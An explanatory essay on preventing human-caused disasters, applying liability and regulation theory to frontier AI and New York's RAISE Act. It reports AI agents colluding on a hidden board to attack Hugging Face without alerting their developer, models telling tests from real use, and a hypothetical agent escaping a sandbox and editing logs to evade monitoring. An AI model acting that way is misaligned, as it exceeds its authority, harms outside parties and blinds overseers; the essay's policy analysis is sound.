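# When Government Regulation Prevents Human-Caused Disasters: AI Harms and the Case of New York's RAISE Act

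## What is a human-caused disaster, and what can prevent one?

A human-caused disaster is a single event or course of conduct in which people, by accident or design, cause many deaths or very large losses. A gas leak at a chemical works or a terrorist attack can be one. *Sudden deaths due to accidental leakage of Lindane from a storage tank*, a field study of a small Indian case, cites a World Health Organization estimate that technological disasters killed 65,000 people worldwide between 2009 and 2018. That is about 6,500 a year, roughly the number of people killed in road crashes every two days. Such disasters are a minor cause of death on average, but people worry about them because the worst ones are so much larger than the average.

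Societies try to prevent human-caused disasters with safety rules, lawsuits, insurance, industry codes, criminal punishment and other means. Scholars of law and economics have long asked which of these suits which danger, and the question has lately come up for artificial intelligence. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the argument over such laws is about whether legislation in general works better than the alternatives against rare, very large harms.

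### Accidents, misuse and slow damage

The standard example of an accident in a hazardous activity is the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank at a plant there that held forty tons of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient. The mixture heated up, a safety valve gave way, and the gas spread over the slum next door. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) describes the safety devices that should have stopped it. The scrubber for neutralising escaping gas had been off for three weeks. The cooling unit had no coolant because the plant was using it elsewhere. The flare for burning off gas had not worked for three months. An estimated 3,800 people died at once, and some estimates put premature deaths over the next two decades at 15,000 to 20,000. Union Carbide, the American parent company, blamed sabotage, but numerous independent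 sources disputed this.

Deliberate misuse is a different problem because somebody is trying to cause the harm. On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The aircraft worked as designed, so a rule that made them less likely to break down would have saved nobody, though reinforced, locked cockpit doors might have. The hijackers would not have obeyed a safety rule, so a useful rule had to bind somebody else, such as the airlines.

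Slow damage from many small acts has no single date and often no identifiable culprit. Broughton describes the small factories clustered around Indian cities, which face looser waste rules because each produces little waste. Together they have helped contaminate the Yamuna, a major source of New Delhi's drinking water, with dangerous levels of lead, chrome and other metals. Passive smoking also does its harm gradually, through many small acts. *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services* (Faure, Visscher and Weber, 2021) points out that each victim's loss may be too small, or its cause too hard to prove, to make suing worthwhile. Damage of this kind can kill more people than any single disaster, but a regulator can measure it, tighten a limit and measure again, which isn't possible with an event that may happen once in fifty years.

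The categories sometimes overlap. After the accident at Bhopal, the abandoned plant kept leaking chemicals into the local groundwater, causing slow damage as well.

### Why a firm may take too little care

Union Carbide knew how to run such a plant more safely, since it did so in West Virginia, but commercial pressure made the Bhopal plant more dangerous. Competition in the chemical industry had led the Indian subsidiary to start making its raw materials on site, which was more hazardous than mixing imported ones. By 1984 demand had slumped, the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and the company was looking for a buyer. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that managers cut back staffing, pay, training and the upkeep of safeguards such as refrigeration. These cuts saved the company money but put people living near the plant in most of the danger.

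Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. Suppose a precaution costs $6 million and removes a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. It prevents $10 million of harm on average, so society is better off with it. But suppose the firm would have to pay only $400 million of that billion, because the people who bear the rest cannot make it pay. The precaution then saves the firm only $4 million on average, so the firm has a financial reason to skip it even if it is neither malicious nor stupid. A conscientious firm might buy the precaution anyway, but a rival that does without it can charge less and take its customers.

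At Bhopal, the external part of the loss was large. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, and families of the dead received $2,200 on average. Broughton reports that if the company had paid at the rates American courts were awarding asbestos victims, the bill would have exceeded the $10 billion it was worth and insured for. The gap between that figure and the settlement gives a rough idea of how much of the loss stayed with the victims. Union Carbide's shares rose 7% on news of the settlement, but this shows only that investors had feared something worse.

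Firms have their own reasons to be careful. An accident can ruin their plant and their reputation, and many managers would hate to hurt anyone. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, accepts that the stronger these pressures are, the less a society needs the law. The case for a legal tool therefore depends on the harm these pressures fail to prevent.

### The tools, and when each one acts

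In Shavell's scheme, the law can intervene at three points. The state can prevent an act, as when it fences off a reservoir or refuses a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for lacking sprinklers. Or it can let victims sue after harm occurs, as hotel guests might after a fire. Only lawsuits must wait for harm, and even they work partly in advance, because a hotel owner who expects to pay for a fire has a reason to prevent one.

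| Tool | How it works | When it acts | Who needs to know what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | A public body enforces legal duties of care | Before harm | The regulator: which precautions are worth their cost |
| Liability | Victims sue, and a court makes the injurer pay | After harm | The firm: its own risks. The victim: who caused the harm |
| Insurance | An insurer takes on the cost of harm for a premium | Sets the price before harm, pays after it | The insurer: how risky each customer is |
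| Self-regulation | Firms or an industry body set and enforce safety rules that no law requires | Before harm | The firms: their own risks and each other's conduct |
| Criminal law | The state punishes forbidden acts, including failed attempts | Before and after harm | Police and prosecutors: who did it, or is about to |
| Taxes | The state charges for the harm an activity is likely to do | Before harm | The state: how large that harm is |
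| Bans | The state forbids a product or activity outright | Before harm | The state: that no level of care would make it worth having |
| Treaties | States promise one another to apply any of these tools | Mostly before harm | Each state: whether the others keep their word |

The last column matters because, by Shavell's rule of thumb, the law should act late when firms know more about a danger than the state does, and early when the state knows more. A government need not work out how dangerous an exposed live wire is if it can make whoever left it there pay for the injuries. But if officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and the people spraying it do not, the threat of a later lawsuit will not change what they do. Officials could instead tell them about the danger, where that is inexpensive and people listen. Faure and colleagues add that a government can do the research once for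 everybody, whereas a firm has little reason to pay for findings that its competitors can copy.

Both situations can occur in one building. An inspector can judge that a hotel should have sprinklers and quickly check that it does. But the inspector cannot say how much wood the basement should hold, and will not be there when somebody leaves oily rags in a closet. So the law commonly regulates the sprinklers and leaves the rags to liability. Shavell says much of this account is conjecture, meant to explain why legal systems look as they do rather than to measure how well they work. Whether lawsuits are enough depends not only on information but also on whether the injurer can pay and whether anyone will sue.

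A tax on expected harm lets the firm choose its own precautions, which is why Shavell would like to see more such taxes and less regulation. A ban removes that choice, and Faure and colleagues would reserve it for activities whose costs to society exceed their benefits even when everyone takes proper care. Few products meet that test. Treaties can help when a danger, or the firm behind it, crosses borders. Broughton argues that enforceable international rules for hazardous industries would have made the plant in Bhopal significantly safer, where the local authorities knew of its problems and were afraid of losing a large employer.

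### Frontier AI and the harms people fear from it

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain how developers make it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts. Developers run very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. Because its abilities come from training rather than hand-written instructions, developers cannot always predict them and understand the model's inner workings poorly. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, so a good test result before release is weaker evidence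 of safety than a boiler's pressure test.

A frontier model usually means one of the most capable models of its day. The RAISE Act defines it more precisely, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Some recent models meet the first definition but not the second. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than that. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's very strongest models may still exceed the threshold.

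Few organisations can build such models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known builders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Chinese builders include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These companies compete hard, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks worse. The critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees on this point but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

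People fear three main large-scale harms from these models, and the first two are forms of misuse. The first is help with biological or chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, though this does not show that they would. The second, cyberattack, is better documented. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. As with the airliners, much still depends on a third party, in this case the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that what a wrongdoer can get from a model depends on the safeguards its developer built and how the developer tested them.

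Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is a kind of accident. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of the time were not capable of it. That judgment looks dated after an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. None alerted OpenAI. The incident was not a disaster, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers,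 and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack that nobody asked for.

AI also does a great deal of everyday harm, such as biased decisions about job applicants or scams that use a cloned voice, which raises different regulatory questions. Each loss is modest, but there are many of them, so officials can count complaints and see whether a rule is working. Laws against discrimination and fraud already apply. The wrongdoer is often an employer or a swindler, and the company that trained the model may be only indirectly involved. If a rule on hiring software fails, a legislature can fix it the following year, but if a rule meant to prevent an engineered epidemic fails, it may be too late to correct it.

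Frontier AI fits Shavell's rule of thumb awkwardly. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, which is a reason to apply the law only after harm occurs. But the models could cause harm too large for anyone to put right, so there is also a case for regulating beforehand.

### When a law counts as effective

Shavell measures a legal system by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the harm those activities do and the cost of enforcing the law. A workable test for a single law follows from this. A law is effective if it lowers expected harm by more than it costs, compared with the best available alternative. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. The costs include what firms spend on complying, what the state spends on enforcement, and the value of useful products that arrive late or never. If *H* is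 expected harm and *C* is cost, a law *L* beats an alternative *A* when

$$H_A - H_L > C_L - C_A$$

A statute that saves more than it costs still fails the test if an available alternative would do better. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A statute that cuts the chance to 0.8% prevents $200 million of expected harm a year. If it costs $70 million a year, its net gain over doing nothing is $130 million. But if a stricter liability rule would cut the chance to 0.85% for only $10 million a year, it would prevent $150 million of expected harm, and its net gain of $140 million would make it the better option. By the same reasoning, an accident that happens despite a statute does not show that the statute failed, unless an available alternative would have done better.

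One gap in the test is that it treats a dollar of harm the same whoever suffers it. Shavell leaves fair distribution to taxes and welfare programmes, an answer the families in Bhopal might not have accepted. It is also hard to tell whether a law has made a rare disaster less likely. If a statute cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8%, the chance of ten years without a disaster would rise only from about 90% to about 92%. A decade without a disaster is therefore almost no evidence of whether the statute worked, and anyone judging such a law has to rely on indirect evidence from smaller accidents, near misses, and the record of other dangerous industries that have been regulated for longer.

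## What does New York's RAISE Act require, and how did it change?

The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has had two quite different versions. The New York legislature passed the first in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers had agreed to replace it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. The first version barred developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous. The replacement drops that ban and requires the largest developers to write down how they handle the worst risks and to follow what they wrote. It also requires developers to tell the state when certain things go wrong.

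### The bill of June 2025

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It dealt with "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

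Two duties made the bill stricter than a disclosure law. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so a developer could not avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

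The bill gave no figure for how much risk was too much. Suppose a company's tests showed that a new model could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and that its filters stopped most such requests but not all. The company would have had to judge whether the remaining risk was reasonable, and if the attorney general disagreed, a court would have decided. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society made this point in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, adding that many laws have the same problem. Courts have a century of cases on what counts as reasonable driving but nothing comparable for frontier models.

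The bill also held a developer responsible for someone else's misuse of its model only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

The remaining requirements were for documentation, and some were demanding. Developers had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show state officials a nearly complete one on request. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The text that passed did not require a yearly independent audit. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), both list this audit, probably because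 they describe an earlier draft.

### What the final Act requires

The final text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S8828, drops both the requirement for safeguards and the ban on deployment. Instead, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten subjects for the framework, including the level of ability at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the precautions it would then take, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally.

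Scholars call this management-based regulation, in which the state makes a firm write and follow its own safety plan instead of prescribing the measures. How much the law demands depends on what the firm writes. Suppose a firm promises in its framework not to sell any model that could help a novice make a virus until outside testers have failed to get past the model's filters. Selling one earlier would then break the law. If the firm promises only to weigh the testers' findings carefully, its framework contains little that it could violate. A company may also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could relax a rule, release a model and publish the change a few weeks later. But a large developer must also publish a report with each new model summarising what it did to follow its framework, so it would be hard to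 hide such a change completely.

These reports are due at or before release. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as what the model is for and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played. In addition, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company's staff may work with a model for months before the public sees anything of it, so these internal-use summaries may be the state's only warning about it.

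Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, on top of the unpaid fees.

| | June 2025 bill | Final Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Group revenue over $500 million in the preceding year; lighter duties for other frontier developers |
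| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model distilled from one for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Harm in question | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's framework promises |
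| Limit on deployment | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None beyond the company's framework |
| Publication | Redacted safety protocol | Framework, and a report with each new model |
| Internal use | Counted as deployment | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
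| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees |
| Attorney general's powers | Penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Lawsuits by individuals under the Act | No | No |

Some changes made the law broader. The threshold for deaths and injuries fell from 100 to just over 50. A model that evades its developer's control now counts as a source of catastrophic risk whether or not it does anything criminal. The law also now requires registration and regular reports on internal use, which the June bill did not.

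The June bill did cover distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains on the output of a larger one. The final Act leaves them out unless they pass the 10^26 threshold themselves. This could matter for Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which fall below that threshold. The June bill would have covered any of them that Anthropic had distilled from a larger frontier model, if the distillation cost enough.

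The switch from spending to revenue matters for companies that build powerful models before they have much to sell. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue that people in the industry believe is doing large training runs. If it trains a frontier model, the final Act will require it to report critical safety incidents and forbid it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, so the Act provides no fine if Safe Superintelligence ignores these duties. Even for a large developer, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision about a major product, though the bad publicity might.

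Under both texts, only the state can enforce the Act, so a person injured by a frontier model cannot sue the developer for violating it. That person can still sue under other laws, because both texts preserve other legal rights. The final Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see little of what developers report. Starting in 2028, the new office must write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details aggregated and the names removed.

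### One break-in under two definitions

Both texts give a developer 72 hours to report an incident, but they define an incident very differently. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a practice network that is supposed to be sealed off. The agent gets out to the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies files that help it finish the test. The other company spends $200,000 cleaning up, and nobody is hurt. This invented case resembles the attack on Hugging Face but is much smaller.

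Under the June bill, the developer would probably have had to report the break-in. It caused no critical harm, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. But the bill also counted four lesser kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. One was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and nobody had asked this agent to attack a real company. Another was a critical failure of technical controls, which describes the leaky practice network fairly well. There is a good argument that the risk of critical harm had increased, because an agent that breaks into one company unasked might do the same to an electricity supplier. The developer's lawyers could reply that the server had a weak password and that the break-in revealed nothing new about the agent.

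The final Act has its own list of four kinds of incident. Stealing or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and in this case nobody stole or altered the weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred also counts, but on the natural reading that means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer did lose control of the agent, but nobody was hurt.

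The only other ground for reporting the break-in is deception. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, provided that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. If the agent simply found an open connection and used it, it deceived nobody, and the Act does not require the developer to report the break-in. If the agent altered its logs to hide the break-in from the monitoring software, the developer probably has to report it, because the test was designed to bring out hacking skill, not deception.

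So the victim could suffer the same damage in two cases, but only one would have to be reported to the state. The loss of control would also have been reportable, even without deception, if the server had controlled a hospital's drug pumps and one patient had been injured.

The final definition therefore leaves out many near misses that could show whether the danger is growing. The new office may be able to cover some of these, since the Act lets it consider adding reporting requirements by regulation.

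### How the governor rewrote the bill

State Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Bores had worked in the technology industry and has a master's degree in machine learning. He told Transformer that AI companies had not kept the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. He showed early drafts to the leading developers, and some responded in detail. He said others, particularly venture capital groups in California, gave no comments and later paid for the campaign against the bill.

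Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. Industry groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress then urged Hochul to veto it. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state that year. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, and its Google ads against the Act appeared more than six million times. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought an earlier bill of his. The AI developers Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

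New York's procedure gave Hochul unusual power over the text. As MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains, lawmakers there traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it, which may not happen until late December if the bill is controversial. In 2023 Hochul waited until 22 December to request a ban on non-compete agreements that had passed in June, and then vetoed it. Instead of vetoing a bill, a governor can offer to sign it if lawmakers promise to pass changes, known as a chapter amendment, in the new year. Sponsors who refuse risk a veto.

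In December 2025, Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that replaced their entire bill with wording almost identical to SB 53, a California law of that year that the industry found easier to accept. The American Prospect reported that this began a ten-day negotiation with a deadline of 19 December. The sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's, and they won back a few provisions. Cooley lists the main differences from SB 53: a 72-hour deadline for incident reports where California allows 15 days, compulsory registration, higher penalties for repeat violations, and an office that can make rules.

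Hochul signed the June bill on the day of the deadline. In her approval message, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in New York Law Journal, 2025). The trade association Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her the same day and welcomed the alignment with California. Lawmakers introduced the agreed replacement in January, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

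Lobbying probably pushed the text towards California's law, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how closely Hochul would have followed California without it. The American Prospect reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and her draft did what Tech:NYC had publicly asked for. But supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her too, and the groups that asked for a veto did not get one. Hochul also had another reason to copy California, because companies find it easier to comply with two similar laws than with two different ones.

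### The super PACs and Bores's run for Congress

Bores then ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, and both sides of the dispute over AI regulation spent money on the race. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate), spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. Groups that favour AI safety rules, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million on his side (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

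Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race.

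We can learn very little from Lasher's win about what Manhattan voters think of AI laws, or about whether $8 million can defeat a candidate. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million from a super PAC that former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed, while the AI money supporting Bores was more than twice the money against him. It is also unclear whether the win was a victory for Bores's AI opponents, because Lasher then told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" and promised the same AI regulation agenda as Bores.

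The spending may have been meant as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such groups partly want to show what happens to lawmakers who regulate AI without the industry's input. Newsday reported during the campaign that Bores had warned the spending would deter others. Any such effect can't be fully measured, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too afraid to write. In New York, though, the governor was publicly considering stricter AI rules within three months of the primary.

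### Preparations and new proposals in late 2026

Under the RAISE Act, an office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will handle registration and receive the incident reports and risk summaries. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the rules on these reports or ignores its own framework.

DIGIT got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

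The attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will also enforce other laws, including rules on how chatbots respond to users who are thinking of suicide, so its staff will have to divide their time between those laws and the RAISE Act.

State oversight of AI is commonly short of staff. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge for AI work in their states, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. DIGIT has an advantage because developers pay for it, but it will have to judge technical documents from companies that can offer AI specialists far more than a state salary. It may also depend on employees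 to reveal what a company leaves out of those documents. The final Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, though in September James's office pointed tech workers to a portal for reporting dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

When Hochul introduced Gilman on 21 September, she said that New York could look into an AI "kill switch", which would go further than the RAISE Act. Edwards (2026) notes in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that she was following California's governor. Hochul had no bill to offer, but one in Congress shows what such a rule might contain. Spangler reports that it would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or completely shut down an AI system. Such a rule would differ from most of the RAISE Act because the state would prescribe a particular safeguard instead of leaving the choice to each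 company's framework.

*AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) reported the same day on a new state bill, the TERMINATOR Act, that would build on the RAISE Act in several significant ways. On 24 November, Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on the sale of toys containing AI chatbots. She said then that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). New York governors give that speech in January, so lawmakers may be debating changes to the RAISE Act within weeks of its taking effect.

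## When are lawsuits and insurance enough?

Nobody can sue under the RAISE Act, so anyone harmed by a frontier model has to rely on ordinary liability law. Societies handle most everyday dangers through that law. If it also worked for the largest dangers, a safety statute would add little except paperwork.

### What liability needs in order to work

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run.

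All four factors usually favour liability for everyday accidents. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in their backyard and hitting the neighbour's garage. The owner knows more about the tree than any official could, and can probably afford to pay for a garage. The neighbour can easily tell who did it. Courts need to act only if a tree hits something, whereas tree inspectors would cost money every year.

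A factory that spreads a carcinogen is at the other extreme. It may take an epidemiologist to recognise the danger, and the harm may cost more than the factory's owner can pay. Someone who gets lung cancer years later may be unable to tell whether it came from the workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. If nobody can prove the cause, the owner has little to fear from a lawsuit.

### The arithmetic of a very large disaster

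Shavell's 1983 paper turns this into a simple model. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society is best off when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

$$x + p(x)h$$

The firm, however, counts only what it will have to pay. If *q* is the chance that a court makes it pay and *w* is the value of its assets, the firm minimises

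$$x + q\,p(x)\min(h, w)$$

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because victims cannot collect more than the firm has. If *q* is 1 and *w* is at least as large as *h*, the two expressions are identical, and the firm takes as much care as society would want. Otherwise it takes too little. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, and liability doesn't fully deter such a firm. Union Carbide would have been judgment-proof after Bhopal if it had faced American rates of compensation.

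Suppose an AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 0.0005 × $500 billion, or $250 million, of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But if the developer has only $20 billion in assets and an even chance of being held liable, the precaution reduces its expected liability by only 0.5 × 0.0005 × $20 billion, or $5 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

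Better courts would not solve this. Even if the developer were certain to be held liable, the precaution would save it only $10 million, and it would need at least $200 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

A regulator could require the precaution, but might also require it of developers for whom it costs more than it saves. Suppose another developer's models are much less capable, so the same precaution prevents only a tenth as much expected harm, or $25 million. It still costs $100 million, so it wastes $75 million. An official who cannot tell the two developers apart has to impose the rule on both or on neither. Imposing it on both is still better, because the $150 million gain at the first company outweighs the $75 million loss at the second. With more than two companies like the second for every one like the first, the rule would cost more than it saves.

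Shavell's main result is that using regulation and lawsuits together is generally best. In his numerical example, different people could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell how much harm any one person could cause. With regulation alone, the best standard makes everyone spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest people and too little for the most dangerous. Suppose instead that everyone also has $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit. The regulator can then lower the standard to $70, because most people will spend more than that anyway for fear of being sued. The standard only increases spending by those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm.

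If people have only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard goes back up to $86.12, and liability adds nothing. The AI developer with $20 billion is in a similar position for the $500 billion disaster. But it could pay for a $10 million accident many times over, so liability can still help reduce its smaller risks.

### How AI developers fare on the four conditions

Developers know more about their AI models than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. But Shavell's basic model assumes that a firm judges its own danger correctly. He also considers a version in which firms underestimate a risk that the regulator understands. Regulation does better in that version, because the threat of a lawsuit won't make a firm guard against a danger it doesn't believe in.

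*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to expect such mistakes in AI. The industry is young, its founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to go ahead. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is a gut feeling, but both men have said that the technology could decide humanity's future, and people who believe that may not worry much about having to pay damages.

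Trout used developers' finances in mid-2025 to test whether each could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to judge because most of their value lay in know-how and in staff who could leave, but investors might have rescued them. Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's biggest problem.

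That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident but not for a $500 billion one. A firm may stand to lose more than its current assets, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners all their future profits. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. Using that figure in the model instead of $20 billion, with an even chance of liability, the precaution saves the owners $75 million rather than $5 million, but they would still not spend $100 million on it.

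The chance of a lawsuit varies greatly, partly because victims don't always know what caused the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and the public learned who was responsible five days later, when OpenAI came forward. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and that OpenAI has not agreed. Hugging Face at least knows who was responsible, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that when a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI played a part.

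Sometimes a company contributes to harm too indirectly for any court to hold it liable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. If terrorists adapt the model to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese developers learn from the model, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system hurts people, no court would hold Meta liable, even though its release helped cause the harm.

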